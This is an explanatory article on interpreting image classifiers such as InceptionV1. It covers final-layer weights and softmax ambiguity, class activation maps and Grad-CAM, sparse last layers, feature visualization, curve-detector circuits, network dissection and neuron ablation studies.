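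Szegedy and colleagues show how fine ImageNet's distinctions can be with photographs of a Siberian husky and an Eskimo dog, which look very similar but belong to different classes. Training pushes the final features of these two dogs apart. It does nothing to keep a husky asleep on a sofa distinct from a husky pulling a sled, since both have the same label. Some late channels may still correspond to ears or fur, but the most accurate description of another might be that it raises the score for "Siberian husky" relative to "Eskimo dog", even if nobody can match it to anything in the picture.

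## Why the final weighted sum is hard to read

The last layer of InceptionV1 looks like the easiest one to read. The weighted sum behind each logit fits on one line:

```
z_c = w_c · f + b_c
```

Here *f* is the list of final features, *w_c* and *b_c* are the weights and bias of class *c*, and the dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the 1,024 products. Together, the 1,000 classes have 1,024,000 weights, about a seventh of the network's total. To find out why a picture scored highly for "Siberian husky", we could print that class's 1,024 products and sort them by size.

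The weights in a small linear model are easy to interpret. If a model predicts the price of a house from its floor area and age, a weight of 2,000 on floor area means that an extra square meter adds 2,000 to the predicted price when age stays the same. The last layer of an image classifier also computes a weighted sum, but the products of its weights and inputs are much harder to interpret.

### What one product can tell us

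The inputs to the image classifier's last layer are learned features without names or units, unlike floor area, which someone chose as an input to the house model.

The features have no fixed units, so we can't compare their weights directly. If we multiply the weights and bias that feed one channel by 10, its activations become ten times as large. If we then divide that channel's weights in the last layer by 10, every logit stays the same. A weight can therefore be small just because its feature takes large values.

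The products depend on a baseline, though not on units. Suppose a feature has a value of about 2 on nearly every picture and a weight of 3 for some class. Its product of about 6 might appear near the top of the list for all those pictures, although it acts more like a bias than evidence. A fairer measure is the weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average over many pictures.

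The baseline matters even more for negative weights. Each final feature is an average of ReLU outputs, so it can't fall below zero, and a feature with a negative weight can only lower the logit. If such a feature is usually active but absent from this picture, its absence raises the logit compared with a typical picture. But the product of the feature and its weight is zero, so the sorted list doesn't show this increase.

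*Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) points out that researchers have studied evidence against a feature far less than evidence for it, and that the standard tools don't suit it. ReLU sets a channel's output to zero whether a picture inhibits it slightly or strongly. The paper proposes looking at pictures that both excite and inhibit a feature, and splitting each picture into its exciting and inhibiting parts.

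Even with names and baselines, the list of products would be long. If each of the 1,024 products were just 0.01 higher for "Siberian husky" than for "Eskimo dog", no single product would stand out, but the logits would differ by 10.24, which gives odds of about 28,000 to 1.

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, measured how much real classifiers rely on many features at once. Their ResNet-50 has 2,048 final features and classified 74.03% of ImageNet pictures correctly. When they kept only the ten largest weights for each class, accuracy fell to 58.46%. When they kept only the other 2,038, it was 55.22%.

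Features also overlap in what they measure. Suppose one feature responds to whiskers and another to cat ears, and the two always have the same value. Weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, −4) then all give the same cat logit, although the last pair makes ears look like evidence against cats. Weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of the squared weights, favors (0.5, 0.5), which has the smallest sum of squares. It therefore spreads the total weight over more features, making each weight smaller.

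Real features are only partly correlated, but the overlap can be large. Wong and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 on ten kinds of scenes. Its accuracy was 83.3% with all the features, 83.6% with only the ten largest weights per class and 81.2% without those ten. Either group of weights was almost enough on its own, so a large weight didn't mean that the classifier needed the feature.

### Only differences between classes count

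Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the weights of a single class are ambiguous. The table shows an example with two final features, two classes and a picture with f = (2, 1), in which we add (−1, 1) to the weights of both classes.

| | Original weights | After adding (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cat weights | (1.5, 0) | (0.5, 1) |
| Dog weights | (0.5, 1) | (−0.5, 2) |
| Cat logit | 3 | 2 |
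| Dog logit | 2 | 1 |
| Probability of cat | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| First feature's contribution to cat | 3 | 1 |

The change adds −2 + 1 = −1 to both logits. The amount can vary between pictures, but it is always the same for both classes, so the two sets of weights give the same probabilities for every picture. A reader might still explain the result differently depending on which set they saw, because the first feature's contribution to cat drops from 3 to 1 and its weight for dog changes from positive to negative.

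The difference between the two classes' weights is (1, −1) in both versions. The first feature raises cat's score relative to dog's by 2 and the second lowers it by 1, so cat finishes 1 ahead. This comparison is reliable, but 1,000 classes form 499,500 pairs. Subtracting the average of all the classes' weights from each class's weights gives a shorter summary. It compares each class with the average class, and it doesn't change when the same shift is added to every class's weights.

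Training does little to remove the ambiguity. For any picture, the slopes of the loss with respect to the logits add up to zero, so each step of ordinary gradient descent raises some classes' weights on a feature and lowers others by the same total. The sum of a feature's weights over all the classes stays at its random starting value unless weight decay shrinks it. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021), which reconstructs pictures from their logits, also notes that training does not push a classifier to relate a shift shared by all the logits to anything in the picture.

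Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) show in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same amount to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if that amount is an arbitrary function of the picture. They conclude that single logits are "meaningless on their own", and so are their gradients, the slopes of a logit with respect to each pixel.

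This argument concerns what is possible, but in practice the gradients of ordinary classifiers often highlight the pixels that people consider important. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this happens because the logits also roughly describe how likely each picture is among pictures of a class. When they trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 to make that description more accurate, its gradients became more structured and informative, but its classification accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. If they are right, a clear gradient map may reflect what the network has learned about how cats typically look more than how it distinguishes cats from dogs.

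### Other coordinates for the same features

We can also rewrite the features themselves. In the two-feature example, we could replace the features with their sum and their difference:

```
g1 = f1 + f2
g2 = f1 − f2
```

The picture with f = (2, 1) now has g = (3, 1). If we change the cat weights to (0.75, 0.75) and the dog weights to (0.75, −0.25), the logits are still 3 and 2. The same is true of any invertible matrix *A*, because the last layer can absorb its inverse:

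```
w · f = (w A⁻¹) · (A f)
```

The last layer alone gives us no reason to prefer *f* to *g*. Neural collapse wouldn't give us one either, because it concerns lengths and angles, which stay the same if we rotate the features and the weights together.

The ReLU before the last layer gives us a reason to prefer the original channels over mixtures of them. A difference such as f1 − f2 can be negative, which a ReLU output can't be. Adding channels before the ReLU can also give a different result from adding them after it. If two channels receive 1 and −1, their ReLU outputs add up to 1, but the ReLU of their sum is 0. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) proves that the only invertible linear changes that can pass through a ReLU are reordering the channels and multiplying each by a positive number. Averaging over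 positions doesn't mix channels, so the same limit applies to InceptionV1's final features.

Godfrey and colleagues tested whether this makes single neurons easier to interpret. They used network dissection, which compares each neuron's responses with a set of predefined concepts, and counted the neurons that matched one. The count fell when they rotated the coordinates of an ImageNet ResNet-50. Rotation made no difference in a version trained without the ReLU at the end of each residual block, and it raised the count in a ConvNeXt, which also lacks that ReLU. Both networks without the ReLU had neurons for far fewer concepts than the original ResNet-50, with or without rotation.

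ReLU gives individual neurons a special status, but the last layer can still use any combination of them. Networks trained for the same task also end up with different neurons. Godfrey and colleagues trained pairs of small networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starts, then joined the early layers of one to the late layers of the other. The combined network was nearly as accurate as the originals when a layer at the joint could mix the channels freely, but it lost appreciable accuracy when that layer could only reorder and rescale them. The loss was less than about ten percentage points at most joints.

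### Splitting the logit over positions

Instead of sorting the evidence by channel, we can sort it by position. Each final feature is the average of a 7×7 feature map, so the logit is a double sum, and we can swap the order:

```
z_c = b_c + Σ_k w_ck · (1/49) Σ_ij A_k(i, j)
    = b_c + (1/49) Σ_ij M_c(i, j)

where M_c(i, j) = Σ_k w_ck · A_k(i, j)
```

A_k(i, j) is the activation of channel *k* at row *i* and column *j*. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) call M_c a class activation map in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. They stretch it to the size of the picture and show it as a heatmap. The map accounts for the entire logit except the bias, which they set to zero because it has almost no effect on accuracy.

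A 7×7 map is coarse, so Zhou and colleagues removed InceptionV1's layers after module 4e to get a 14×14 map, added a convolution with 1,024 filters and trained the network further. This raised its top-five classification error from 11.3% to 13.2%. They then located objects by drawing a box around the largest region where the map exceeded 20% of its maximum. The top-five error for this task, which requires both the right label and an accurate box, was 43.0%, compared with 49.3% for the original network. With a more elaborate method of choosing boxes, the modified network had an error of 37.1% on the test set. It was trained only on labels, but its error was close to the 34.2% of an AlexNet trained with boxes.

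Class activation maps require a network that averages its last feature maps and passes the averages straight to a linear layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed this restriction. They replace each weight with the average slope of the logit with respect to that channel's activations:

```
α_ck = average over i, j of ∂z_c / ∂A_k(i, j)
L_c(i, j) = max( 0, Σ_k α_ck · A_k(i, j) )
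```

For module 5b of InceptionV1, the slope is w_ck / 49 at every position, so the result is the class activation map multiplied by a constant, with negative values set to zero. When more layers follow the chosen one, the slopes are only a local approximation. Taking the maximum with zero hides the regions that count against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues found that without this step, the maps sometimes covered more than the intended object.

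Both methods add up all the channels at each position, so they show where the evidence is but not what it consists of. A value of 6 could come from one strong ear channel, from hundreds of weak texture channels, or from large positive and negative terms that nearly cancel. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that a map can easily locate a cat without making clear why the network chose "tiger cat". They multiply the map by a finer pixel-level one, which brings out stripes and pointed ears in their example, but a person still has to recognize those details.

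Sometimes a person can guess which feature a network uses from the part of a picture that a heatmap highlights. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses, and it did worse on new pictures than on its validation set. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network was using gender. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses to the training pictures, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

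The locations in a heatmap are also less certain than they look. Each position in the 7×7 grid can depend on every pixel, so the split is exact across grid positions but not across regions of the picture. The softmax ambiguity affects the maps too. Suppose the grid in the two-feature example has two positions. The first feature is 4 on the left and 0 on the right, and the second is 0 on the left and 2 on the right, so the averages are still (2, 1).

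| Map values (left, right) | Original weights | After adding (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Dog | 2, 2 | −2, 4 |
| Cat minus dog | 4, −2 | 4, −2 |

All the evidence for cat is on the left with the original weights. Shifting the weights spreads it evenly over both sides without changing the probabilities. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect in a real network, using a modification that makes all the logits depend strongly on the units in one corner of the last pooling layer. The modification radically changes the Grad-CAM heatmap but doesn't affect the probabilities.

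### Keeping position and features together

The full sum for one class has 50,176 terms, one for each channel at each position. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) takes the whole list of activations at one position and tries to show what the list represents, without combining terms across channels or positions.

Researchers ran a million ImageNet training pictures through InceptionV1 and recorded the list of activations at one random position in each. They arranged the lists on a plane, with similar ones close together, divided the plane into cells and averaged the lists in each cell. They then used feature visualization to turn each average into an image, synthesizing a picture that strongly produces that pattern of activations.

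To estimate how much each cell supports a class, researchers multiplied the cell's activations by the slopes of the class's logit with respect to those activations. This is exact for module 5b, where the path to the logits is linear, and approximate for earlier modules. In module 4d, the cells that supported "fireboat" showed windows, cranes and water. The windows supported "streetcar" even more, so identifying a fireboat takes the combination of these features.

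Carter and colleagues compared similar classes by plotting the difference in support between them, which doesn't change when the same amount is added to every logit. One cell that favored "scuba diver" over "snorkel" showed something round, shiny and metallic, and it also strongly supported "steam locomotive". They concluded that the network was using the same detector for locomotives and air tanks. Another cell favored "great white shark" over "grey whale" and also supported "baseball", apparently because the red stitching on a baseball resembles a shark's teeth and pink mouth.

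The researchers tested the second idea by pasting a baseball into a picture of a grey whale. The top label changed to "great white shark", and with a larger baseball it changed to "baseball". Across ten such patches, each tried on 1,000 pictures, the label changed to the intended class in about two in five cases. The researchers chose these examples by hand and tested only one network, and they warn that many comparisons don't reveal a patch that works. Even so, they found these weaknesses by reading the network's features and then confirmed them on altered pictures.

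### Carrying the sum back to the pixels

Pixels are at least familiar, so we could try to write the logit as a weighted sum of pixels instead. For a single picture, this is possible. Once we know which ReLUs output zero and which inputs max pooling selects, only fixed weighted sums remain, and they combine into one:

```
z_c = v_c(x) · x + d_c(x)
```

Here *x* is the list of 150,528 pixel values. The effective weights v_c(x) are the gradient of the logit, and d_c(x) is the combined effect of the biases. The same weights apply to nearby pictures until a ReLU switches on or off or max pooling selects a different input. InceptionV1 is a slight exception because its two early normalization steps involve division. For that network, the formula is exact only if we start from the activations after the second step.

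The difficulty is that the effective weights change from picture to picture. Take a network that measures the contrast between two pixels:

```
z = max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2 − x1)
```

The pictures (5, 3) and (3, 5) both give z = 2, but the effective weights are (1, −1) for the first and (−1, 1) for the second. Brightening the first pixel therefore raises the score of (5, 3) and lowers the score of (3, 5). Each pair of weights is correct for its own picture, but neither describes the whole network.

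The biases also contribute to the score. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019), an earlier paper by Srinivas and Fleuret, proves that in a ReLU network without biases, the pixels multiplied by their gradients add up to the exact score. Each bias adds another term, equal to the bias multiplied by its gradient. In VGG-16, no single layer's bias terms outlined the object well, but a map that combined the terms from all the layers with the pixel gradient did. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, notes that the practical version of this method drops the bias terms of the fully connected layer, so its heatmaps deviate from the exact sum.

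Taking the gradient of the probability instead of the logit avoids the problem of common shifts. But the slope of a probability with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and about 0.001 at 99.9%, so the map fades as the classifier becomes more certain. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) reports that early researchers had recognized this problem. The gradient of the difference between two logits avoids both problems, but it explains only the choice between those two classes.

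### Sparse last layers

The most direct way to make the sum readable is to shorten it. Wong and colleagues kept the features of a trained network and replaced its last layer with one in which most weights are zero. They first rescaled every feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, which gives the features common units and a common baseline. Then they fitted new weights with a penalty called the elastic net:

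```
loss + λ · ( α · Σ|w| + (1 − α)/2 · Σw² )
```

The absolute values pull every weight toward zero by the same amount. If the pull is 0.1, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.4 and a weight of 0.05 becomes exactly zero. The squares make the solution unique and tend to bring correlated features into the sum together. When λ is large, all the weights are zero, and as λ decreases, more features enter. Wong and colleagues computed 100 steps along this path, which took about six hours for ImageNet. They then chose the sparsest layer whose validation accuracy was within 5% of the best.

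They found that an accurate ImageNet layer needs only about 20 features per class instead of 2,048. The table shows the accuracy of the layers they chose with all the remaining weights, with only the ten largest weights per class, and with those ten removed.

| Network and task | Original layer | Sparse layer | Only the ten largest | Without the ten largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.03% | 72.24% | 69.78% | 10.84% |
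| Wide ResNet-50, ImageNet | 77.07% | 73.48% | 73.45% | 0.91% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50, ImageNet | 61.23% | 59.99% | 45.82% | 19.83% |
| ResNet-50, ten kinds of scenes | 83.30% | 77.40% | 77.40% | 10.00% |

Making the final layer sparse lowered the standard ImageNet network's accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. The ten largest weights in the sparse layer account for most of its accuracy, which wasn't true of the original layer. This is less true of the adversarially trained network, which learned from pictures altered to fool it.

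Wong and colleagues then tested whether people could predict the classifier's behavior. Each task showed feature visualizations and weights for five features of an unnamed class, followed by three photographs. Participants had to pick the photograph that the classifier rated most likely to belong to that class. They were right 63.0% of the time for the sparse layer and 35.6% for the original, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Even when the correct photograph belonged to a different class, they were right 57.3% of the time for the sparse layer.

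Part of this large difference may come from how much of the sum people saw. The sparse layer in this test used about 39 features per class, so the five features people saw were a much larger share of it than of the original layer. The test also used an adversarially trained network, because feature visualizations of standard networks are often hard to interpret.

A sparse layer replaces the original one, so what people learn from it might not apply to the original. One of Wong and colleagues' tests on text suggests that some of it does. They examined a language model that classifies comments as toxic or harmless, which its developers had trained not to treat mentions of identity groups as toxic. The sparse layer showed that the model now treated these mentions as strong evidence *against* toxicity. Adding "christianity" to toxic comments made the sparse version label them harmless 74.4% of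 the time and the original version 62.2% of the time, although the problem was harder to see in the original's weights.

Sparsity also makes some errors easier to trace. In over 30% of the sparse ImageNet layer's errors, setting a single feature to zero corrected the label. People also looked at pictures that the adversarially trained network had misclassified, each alongside the feature that had contributed most to the wrong label. They judged that feature's pattern to be present in 70.7% of the pictures, compared with 16.6% for randomly chosen features.

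The features still have no names. To look for names, Wong and colleagues showed people pictures from two classes that share a feature, such as marimba and ice lolly, and asked them to describe any common pattern. People found one in 20% more cases for the sparse layer than for the original. But the test covered only features with a substantial weight in both classes, and a short description doesn't show what else the feature responds to. Both layers use the same 2,048 features, so the sparse layer can select the ones that are easier to name but can't make any of them clearer.

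### Sparse directions and sparse features

More recent work changes the features as well as the weights. *Line of Sight* (2025) studies a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text. It leaves the model unchanged and rewrites its class directions using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes activations as a few active items from a large learned dictionary. The directions that separate ImageNet classes needed fewer than 100 dictionary items for a good approximation, far fewer than random directions did. Approximations with 20 items changed the model's output about as well as the original directions did. Items with positive coefficients responded to pictures of one class, and items with negative coefficients responded to pictures of the other, so the evidence against a class was readable too.

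*Sparse CLIP* (2026) trains CLIP to produce sparse features. CLIP is a pair of networks trained to match pictures with captions. It can classify a picture by comparing the picture's features with those of each class name, so the text features replace the last layer's weights. The paper reports interpretable features without a loss of performance. It argues that interpretability and accuracy needn't conflict, but says this needs confirmation in other designs and with other kinds of data.

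*QPM* (2025) restricts the last layer much more severely. According to *MonoQPM* (2026), every QPM weight is either 0 or 1, and a class typically has at most five features. The logit is the sum of those features. Most common shifts and changes of coordinates are impossible because they would produce weights other than 0 and 1.

To build such a classifier, developers first train an ordinary network with an extra loss that encourages its features to differ from one another. They then run an optimization that selects a small set of features, avoiding ones that are too similar, and assigns them to classes they correlate with. Finally, they keep the assignments fixed and train the features further, so that each adapts to the classes that share it. *QPM* reports that accuracy is higher when every class has exactly the same number of features than when the number varies around the same average.

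In one QPM example, "Rottweiler" and "Greater Swiss Mountain Dog" share two features, which add the same amount to both logits. Only the features that the breeds don't share can separate them. People name the features of a concept bottleneck in advance, but QPM learns its features from pictures and labels, so someone still has to work out what each one responds to.

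## The view that neurons and their connections can be read one by one

QPM and similar designs change a classifier to make it easier to read. Other researchers think that ordinary classifiers are already readable if people study them one channel at a time. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, make three claims:

1. Features are the basic units of a neural network. They correspond to directions in a layer, and often to single neurons, and people can understand them.
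2. Weights connect features into *circuits*, which people can understand too.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and on different tasks.

A circuit is a set of features and the weights between them that together compute something. The second claim depends on the first, because we can't interpret a weight without knowing what its input channel responds to. If that channel responds to wheels, a positive weight means that a wheel at a certain position counts toward whatever the next channel detects. If the third claim is false, this work is less useful, because people will have to start again with every new network.

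Olah and colleagues call all three claims speculative. Distill, the online journal that published them, followed up with a series of articles meant to go through the roughly 10,000 neurons of the InceptionV1 network one by one.

### Photographs that activate a channel

The simplest way to study a channel is to run many photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate the channel most. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, did this with a network much like AlexNet, using the top nine photographs for each channel.

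They also traced each activation back to the pixels. They set every other activation in the layer to zero and ran the layers in reverse, using flipped copies of the same filters. At each pooling step, they put each value back where the maximum came from. The result shows which structures in the photograph produced the activation. For one channel in the fifth layer, the nine photographs seemed to have nothing in common until this method showed that the channel was responding to grass in the background.

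Channels in the second layer responded to corners and colored edges, and those in the third responded to textures such as mesh. Some channels in the fourth layer responded to dog faces or birds' legs, and some in the fifth responded to whole objects such as keyboards.

Zeiler and Fergus used these pictures to improve AlexNet. They saw that its first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between, and that the large stride caused artifacts in the second layer. They reduced the filters from 11×11 to 7×7 and the stride from 4 to 2. The top-five error on validation pictures fell from 18.1% in their copy of AlexNet to 16.5%. This was an early practical success for reading channels, although the faults were in the first two layers, which are the easiest to read.

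They also slid a gray square over photographs and recorded what changed. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face reduced the activation of a dog-face channel and the probability of "Pomeranian". With the face covered and the ball visible, the top label became "tennis ball".

### Synthesizing a picture

Photographs can't always separate a feature from things that usually appear with it. For example, a channel that responds to dog fur and one that responds to dog heads might have many of the same top photographs. *Feature visualization* gets around this by synthesizing a picture that activates the channel strongly. It starts with random noise, runs the network, and uses backpropagation to find the slope of the channel's activation with respect to every pixel. It then moves each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats:

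```
x ← x + η · ∂a_k/∂x
```

Here *x* is the picture, a_k is the activation of channel *k* and η is the step size. Unlike training, this process adjusts the picture and keeps the weights fixed.

When the 3×3 edge filter from the start of the report is applied to a single patch, the slope for each pixel before the ReLU is its weight, which is −1 on the left, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. Each step darkens the left column and brightens the right one until they reach 0 and 255. The middle column keeps its random starting values, so the result is an edge with some noise.

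In deeper layers, noise dominates the images. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) found in *Feature Visualization* that the plain method produces fine, meaningless patterns that activate the channel strongly but don't occur in photographs. They don't fully understand why, but part of the cause seems to be that strided convolutions and pooling pass gradients back unevenly, which creates a checkerboard pattern.

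They describe three kinds of constraint that help:

- **Smoothing.** We can penalize differences between neighboring pixels or blur the picture at each step. This removes noise, but it also removes real edges.
- **Small transformations.** We can shift, rotate or rescale the picture slightly before each step. A pattern then has to activate the channel in many slightly different positions, which fine noise usually doesn't do.
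- **A learned model of pictures.** We can search only among pictures that a second network can generate. These look the most realistic, but it is hard to tell which details come from the classifier and which from the second network.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert mainly used small transformations. At each of 2,560 steps, they shifted the picture by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. They also described the picture as a sum of waves instead of separate pixels, and scaled the waves so that fine detail didn't develop faster than coarse shapes.

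A single synthesized picture can still mislead. For one channel in module 4a, the picture had eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. The researchers then synthesized several pictures at once, rewarding differences between them. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, so the channel seemed to respond mostly to fur. Photographs supported this, including one of a spoon whose color and texture resembled dog fur. Some channels had no single description. For example, one in module 4e responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

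### How ten channels respond to curves

Most researchers accept that the first layer of a classifier detects edges, but many doubt that later layers have detectors for ears or cars. Curve detectors fall between these two cases. Module 3b of InceptionV1 has ten channels that seem to respond to curves, each at a different orientation. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) expected to spend a week studying them for *Curve Detectors* but spent months.

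Feature visualization produced curves for every channel in the family, even with a reward for variety. The results from photographs were less clear. The researchers focused on channel 379, which was active in 11% of cases. Many of the photographs that activated it most were of clocks, so it could have been a clock detector.

To check, Cammarata sorted more than 800 pictures by hand, without seeing the activations, into four groups: curves at the right orientation, imperfect curves, curves at the wrong orientation and no curve. The groups matched different ranges of activation well. But strong activations were rare, and many of the pictures that weakly activated the channel had a curve at the wrong orientation or no curve.

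How much these weak activations matter depends on whether we count pictures or add up the channel's output. Suppose a channel outputs 10 on ninety pictures and 200 on ten pictures. The strong activations occur on only 10% of the pictures, but they make up 2,000 of the total output of 2,900, or 69%. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of channel 379's total output. Cammarata and colleagues think the rest is mostly labeling errors and noise. When they traced activations back to module 3a, they found faint curves in many pictures that Cammarata had labeled as having none. Their explanation is plausible, but the labels came from one person, and 55% is low enough that the channel could also have a weaker second function.

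The researchers also drew their own curves, which let them vary one property at a time. The drawings activated the channels up to 24 standard deviations above their average. Changing the color or brightness, or filling in the shape, made little difference. Straight edges and angles activated the channels less than curves did. But barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift an activation by several standard deviations, so even a channel with a clear description can be hard to predict exactly.

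Finally, they rotated photographs that activated one of the channels. As that channel's activation fell, the activation of the channel for the next orientation rose. The ten channels cover most orientations but leave some gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports more curve features that help fill these gaps.

### How weights build a curve

These experiments treat the channel as something to test from outside. Olah and colleagues add evidence from the weights. The following simplified example detects an arch using three line detectors, each of which outputs 1 where its line is present and 0 elsewhere:

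| Weight at each position | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising line (/) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Level line (—) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Falling line (\\) | −1 | 0 | 1 |

An arch rises on the left, is level in the middle and falls on the right, so it scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. A level line scores 1, a rising line scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and an upside-down arch scores −1 + 1 − 1 = −1. With a bias of −1 followed by ReLU, the arch gives 2 and the other three give 0. Anyone who knows what the three detectors respond to can tell from the table that the new channel detects arches.

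The real weights have a similar structure. A 5×5 grid of weights connects each early curve detector in module 3a to each curve detector in module 3b. When two detectors have similar orientations, the large positive weights in their grid form a curve. When their orientations are opposite, the weights along the curve are negative. The grids rotate with the detectors' orientations, so an explanation of one curve detector largely explains the rest of the family.

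Each grid comes from multiplying a 1×1 filter by a 5×5 filter, which ignores the ReLU between them. Olah and colleagues also don't understand the role of many smaller weights.

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) tests the explanation by rebuilding the detectors. The researchers wrote a short program that set the weights of a new network without any training. The network combines edge detectors into line detectors, lines into small curves, and lines and small curves into larger curves. It has hundreds of neurons in five layers and about 50,000 parameters. On drawn curves of various sizes and orientations, its curve detectors responded much like the ones in InceptionV1, but they handled changes in color and texture less well.

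The rebuilt network shows that the researchers understood a mechanism well enough to make it work. But the original channels may also do something else, which the rebuilt network wouldn't reveal because it contains only what the researchers put into it.

### Cars and dog heads

Olah and colleagues describe circuits for objects too. A channel in module 4c detects cars by combining channels from the previous module that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. Its weights favor windows at the top of the region and wheels at the bottom, so a picture with the right parts in the wrong places activates it less. In the next module, the car feature is spread over several channels that mostly respond to dogs.

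Another circuit detects dog heads from different angles. Over several layers, one group of channels responds to heads facing left and another to heads facing right. Each group has negative weights to the other. A later channel adds the two groups' outputs and so responds to heads facing either way. The researchers were surprised that training had produced separate paths, because the network could have ignored the arrangement of eyes, snout and fur.

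In the 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah reported removing a channel that detects a head and neck facing right, after which the network misclassified animals facing right. The view that neurons and their connections can be read one by one needs to pass tests like this for its descriptions to make channels understandable.

Some channels respond to things nobody had thought to look for. One family responds to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, which can help find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Olah and colleagues argue that people can recognize unfamiliar features like this one, not only those they expected.

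The evidence for their third claim is weaker. They found curve detectors and these fine-to-smooth detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG-19 and a ResNet, but call the evidence anecdotal and limited to a couple of simple features.

### Are single neurons special?

All of this assumes that it makes sense to study channels individually. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues doubted this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They collected the pictures that most activated single neurons, then did the same for random directions, which mix all the neurons in a layer. In a network trained on MNIST, the pictures for one random direction might share a loop or a stroke, just as the pictures for one neuron did, and the results for AlexNet were similar. They concluded that the meaning was in the layer as a whole rather than in its individual neurons.

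They judged the pictures by eye and didn't count how often each kind of direction had a clear meaning. Pictures at the extreme end of any direction may have similar activations, so they might look somewhat alike even if the direction has no special role.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgment with a count. They assembled a set of pictures in which people had marked the pixels that belong to about 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colors. For each channel, they highlighted the places where its activation was in its top 0.5%, then compared the highlighted area with the marked area for each concept:

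```
IoU = highlighted and marked area / highlighted or marked area
```

IoU stands for intersection over union. If the highlighted area is 200 pixels, the marked area is 300 and they share 100, the score is 100/400 = 0.25. Bau and colleagues counted a channel as a detector for its highest-scoring concept if that score was above 0.04.

That is a low threshold, since two areas of equal size pass if they share about 8% of each area's pixels. But a high threshold could reject correct matches for common concepts. If a concept covers a tenth of all the pixels and a channel highlights only 0.5% of them, the score can't be much above 0.05 even if every highlighted pixel is correct.

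Network Dissection compared its automatic labels with people's judgments on an AlexNet trained to recognize places. For channels in the last convolutional layer that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human ones. The list of concepts had few good names for simple patterns, and the method could only assign labels from that list.

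*Network Dissection: Quantifying Interpretability of Deep Visual Representations* (2017) describes a test in which a random rotation replaced each of the 256 channels in a classifier's last convolutional layer with a mixture of all of them. The number of different concepts with a matching channel fell by 80%, although the rest of the network would still give the same labels if it first undid the rotation. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of this work, reports that single channels also matched most concepts better than the best rotated mixtures did.

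This is good evidence that single neurons are special in these networks, and the ReLU after each layer helps explain why. It doesn't show that every neuron is readable, or that neurons are always the best directions to study. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that random directions often seemed meaningful too, but less often than single neurons did.

The number of concepts that individual neurons match also depends on how the network is trained. Bau and colleagues found that different random starts led to similar numbers of matched concepts, but batch normalization lowered the number considerably without lowering accuracy. They suggest that batch normalization lets the network rotate its features more easily during training.

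### What happens when neurons are removed

Researchers use *ablation* to test whether a channel that matches a concept also affects the classifier's output. They switch off part of the network, usually by setting a channel's activations to zero, and measure how the output changes.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to ask whether neurons that favor one class matter more than others. They measured class selectivity by comparing a neuron's average activation for its favorite class with its average for all the others:

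```
selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)
```

A neuron that averages 6 on pictures of buses and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A neuron that is active only for buses has a selectivity of 1.

Morcos and colleagues ablated neurons in a small network trained on MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. On MNIST, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so the more selective channels tended to matter less. On ImageNet, removing selective channels was no more damaging than removing others. Ablation harmed networks that had memorized random labels more than networks trained on correct ones. The researchers suggested that selective neurons, which had been studied the most, might not be necessary for good performance.

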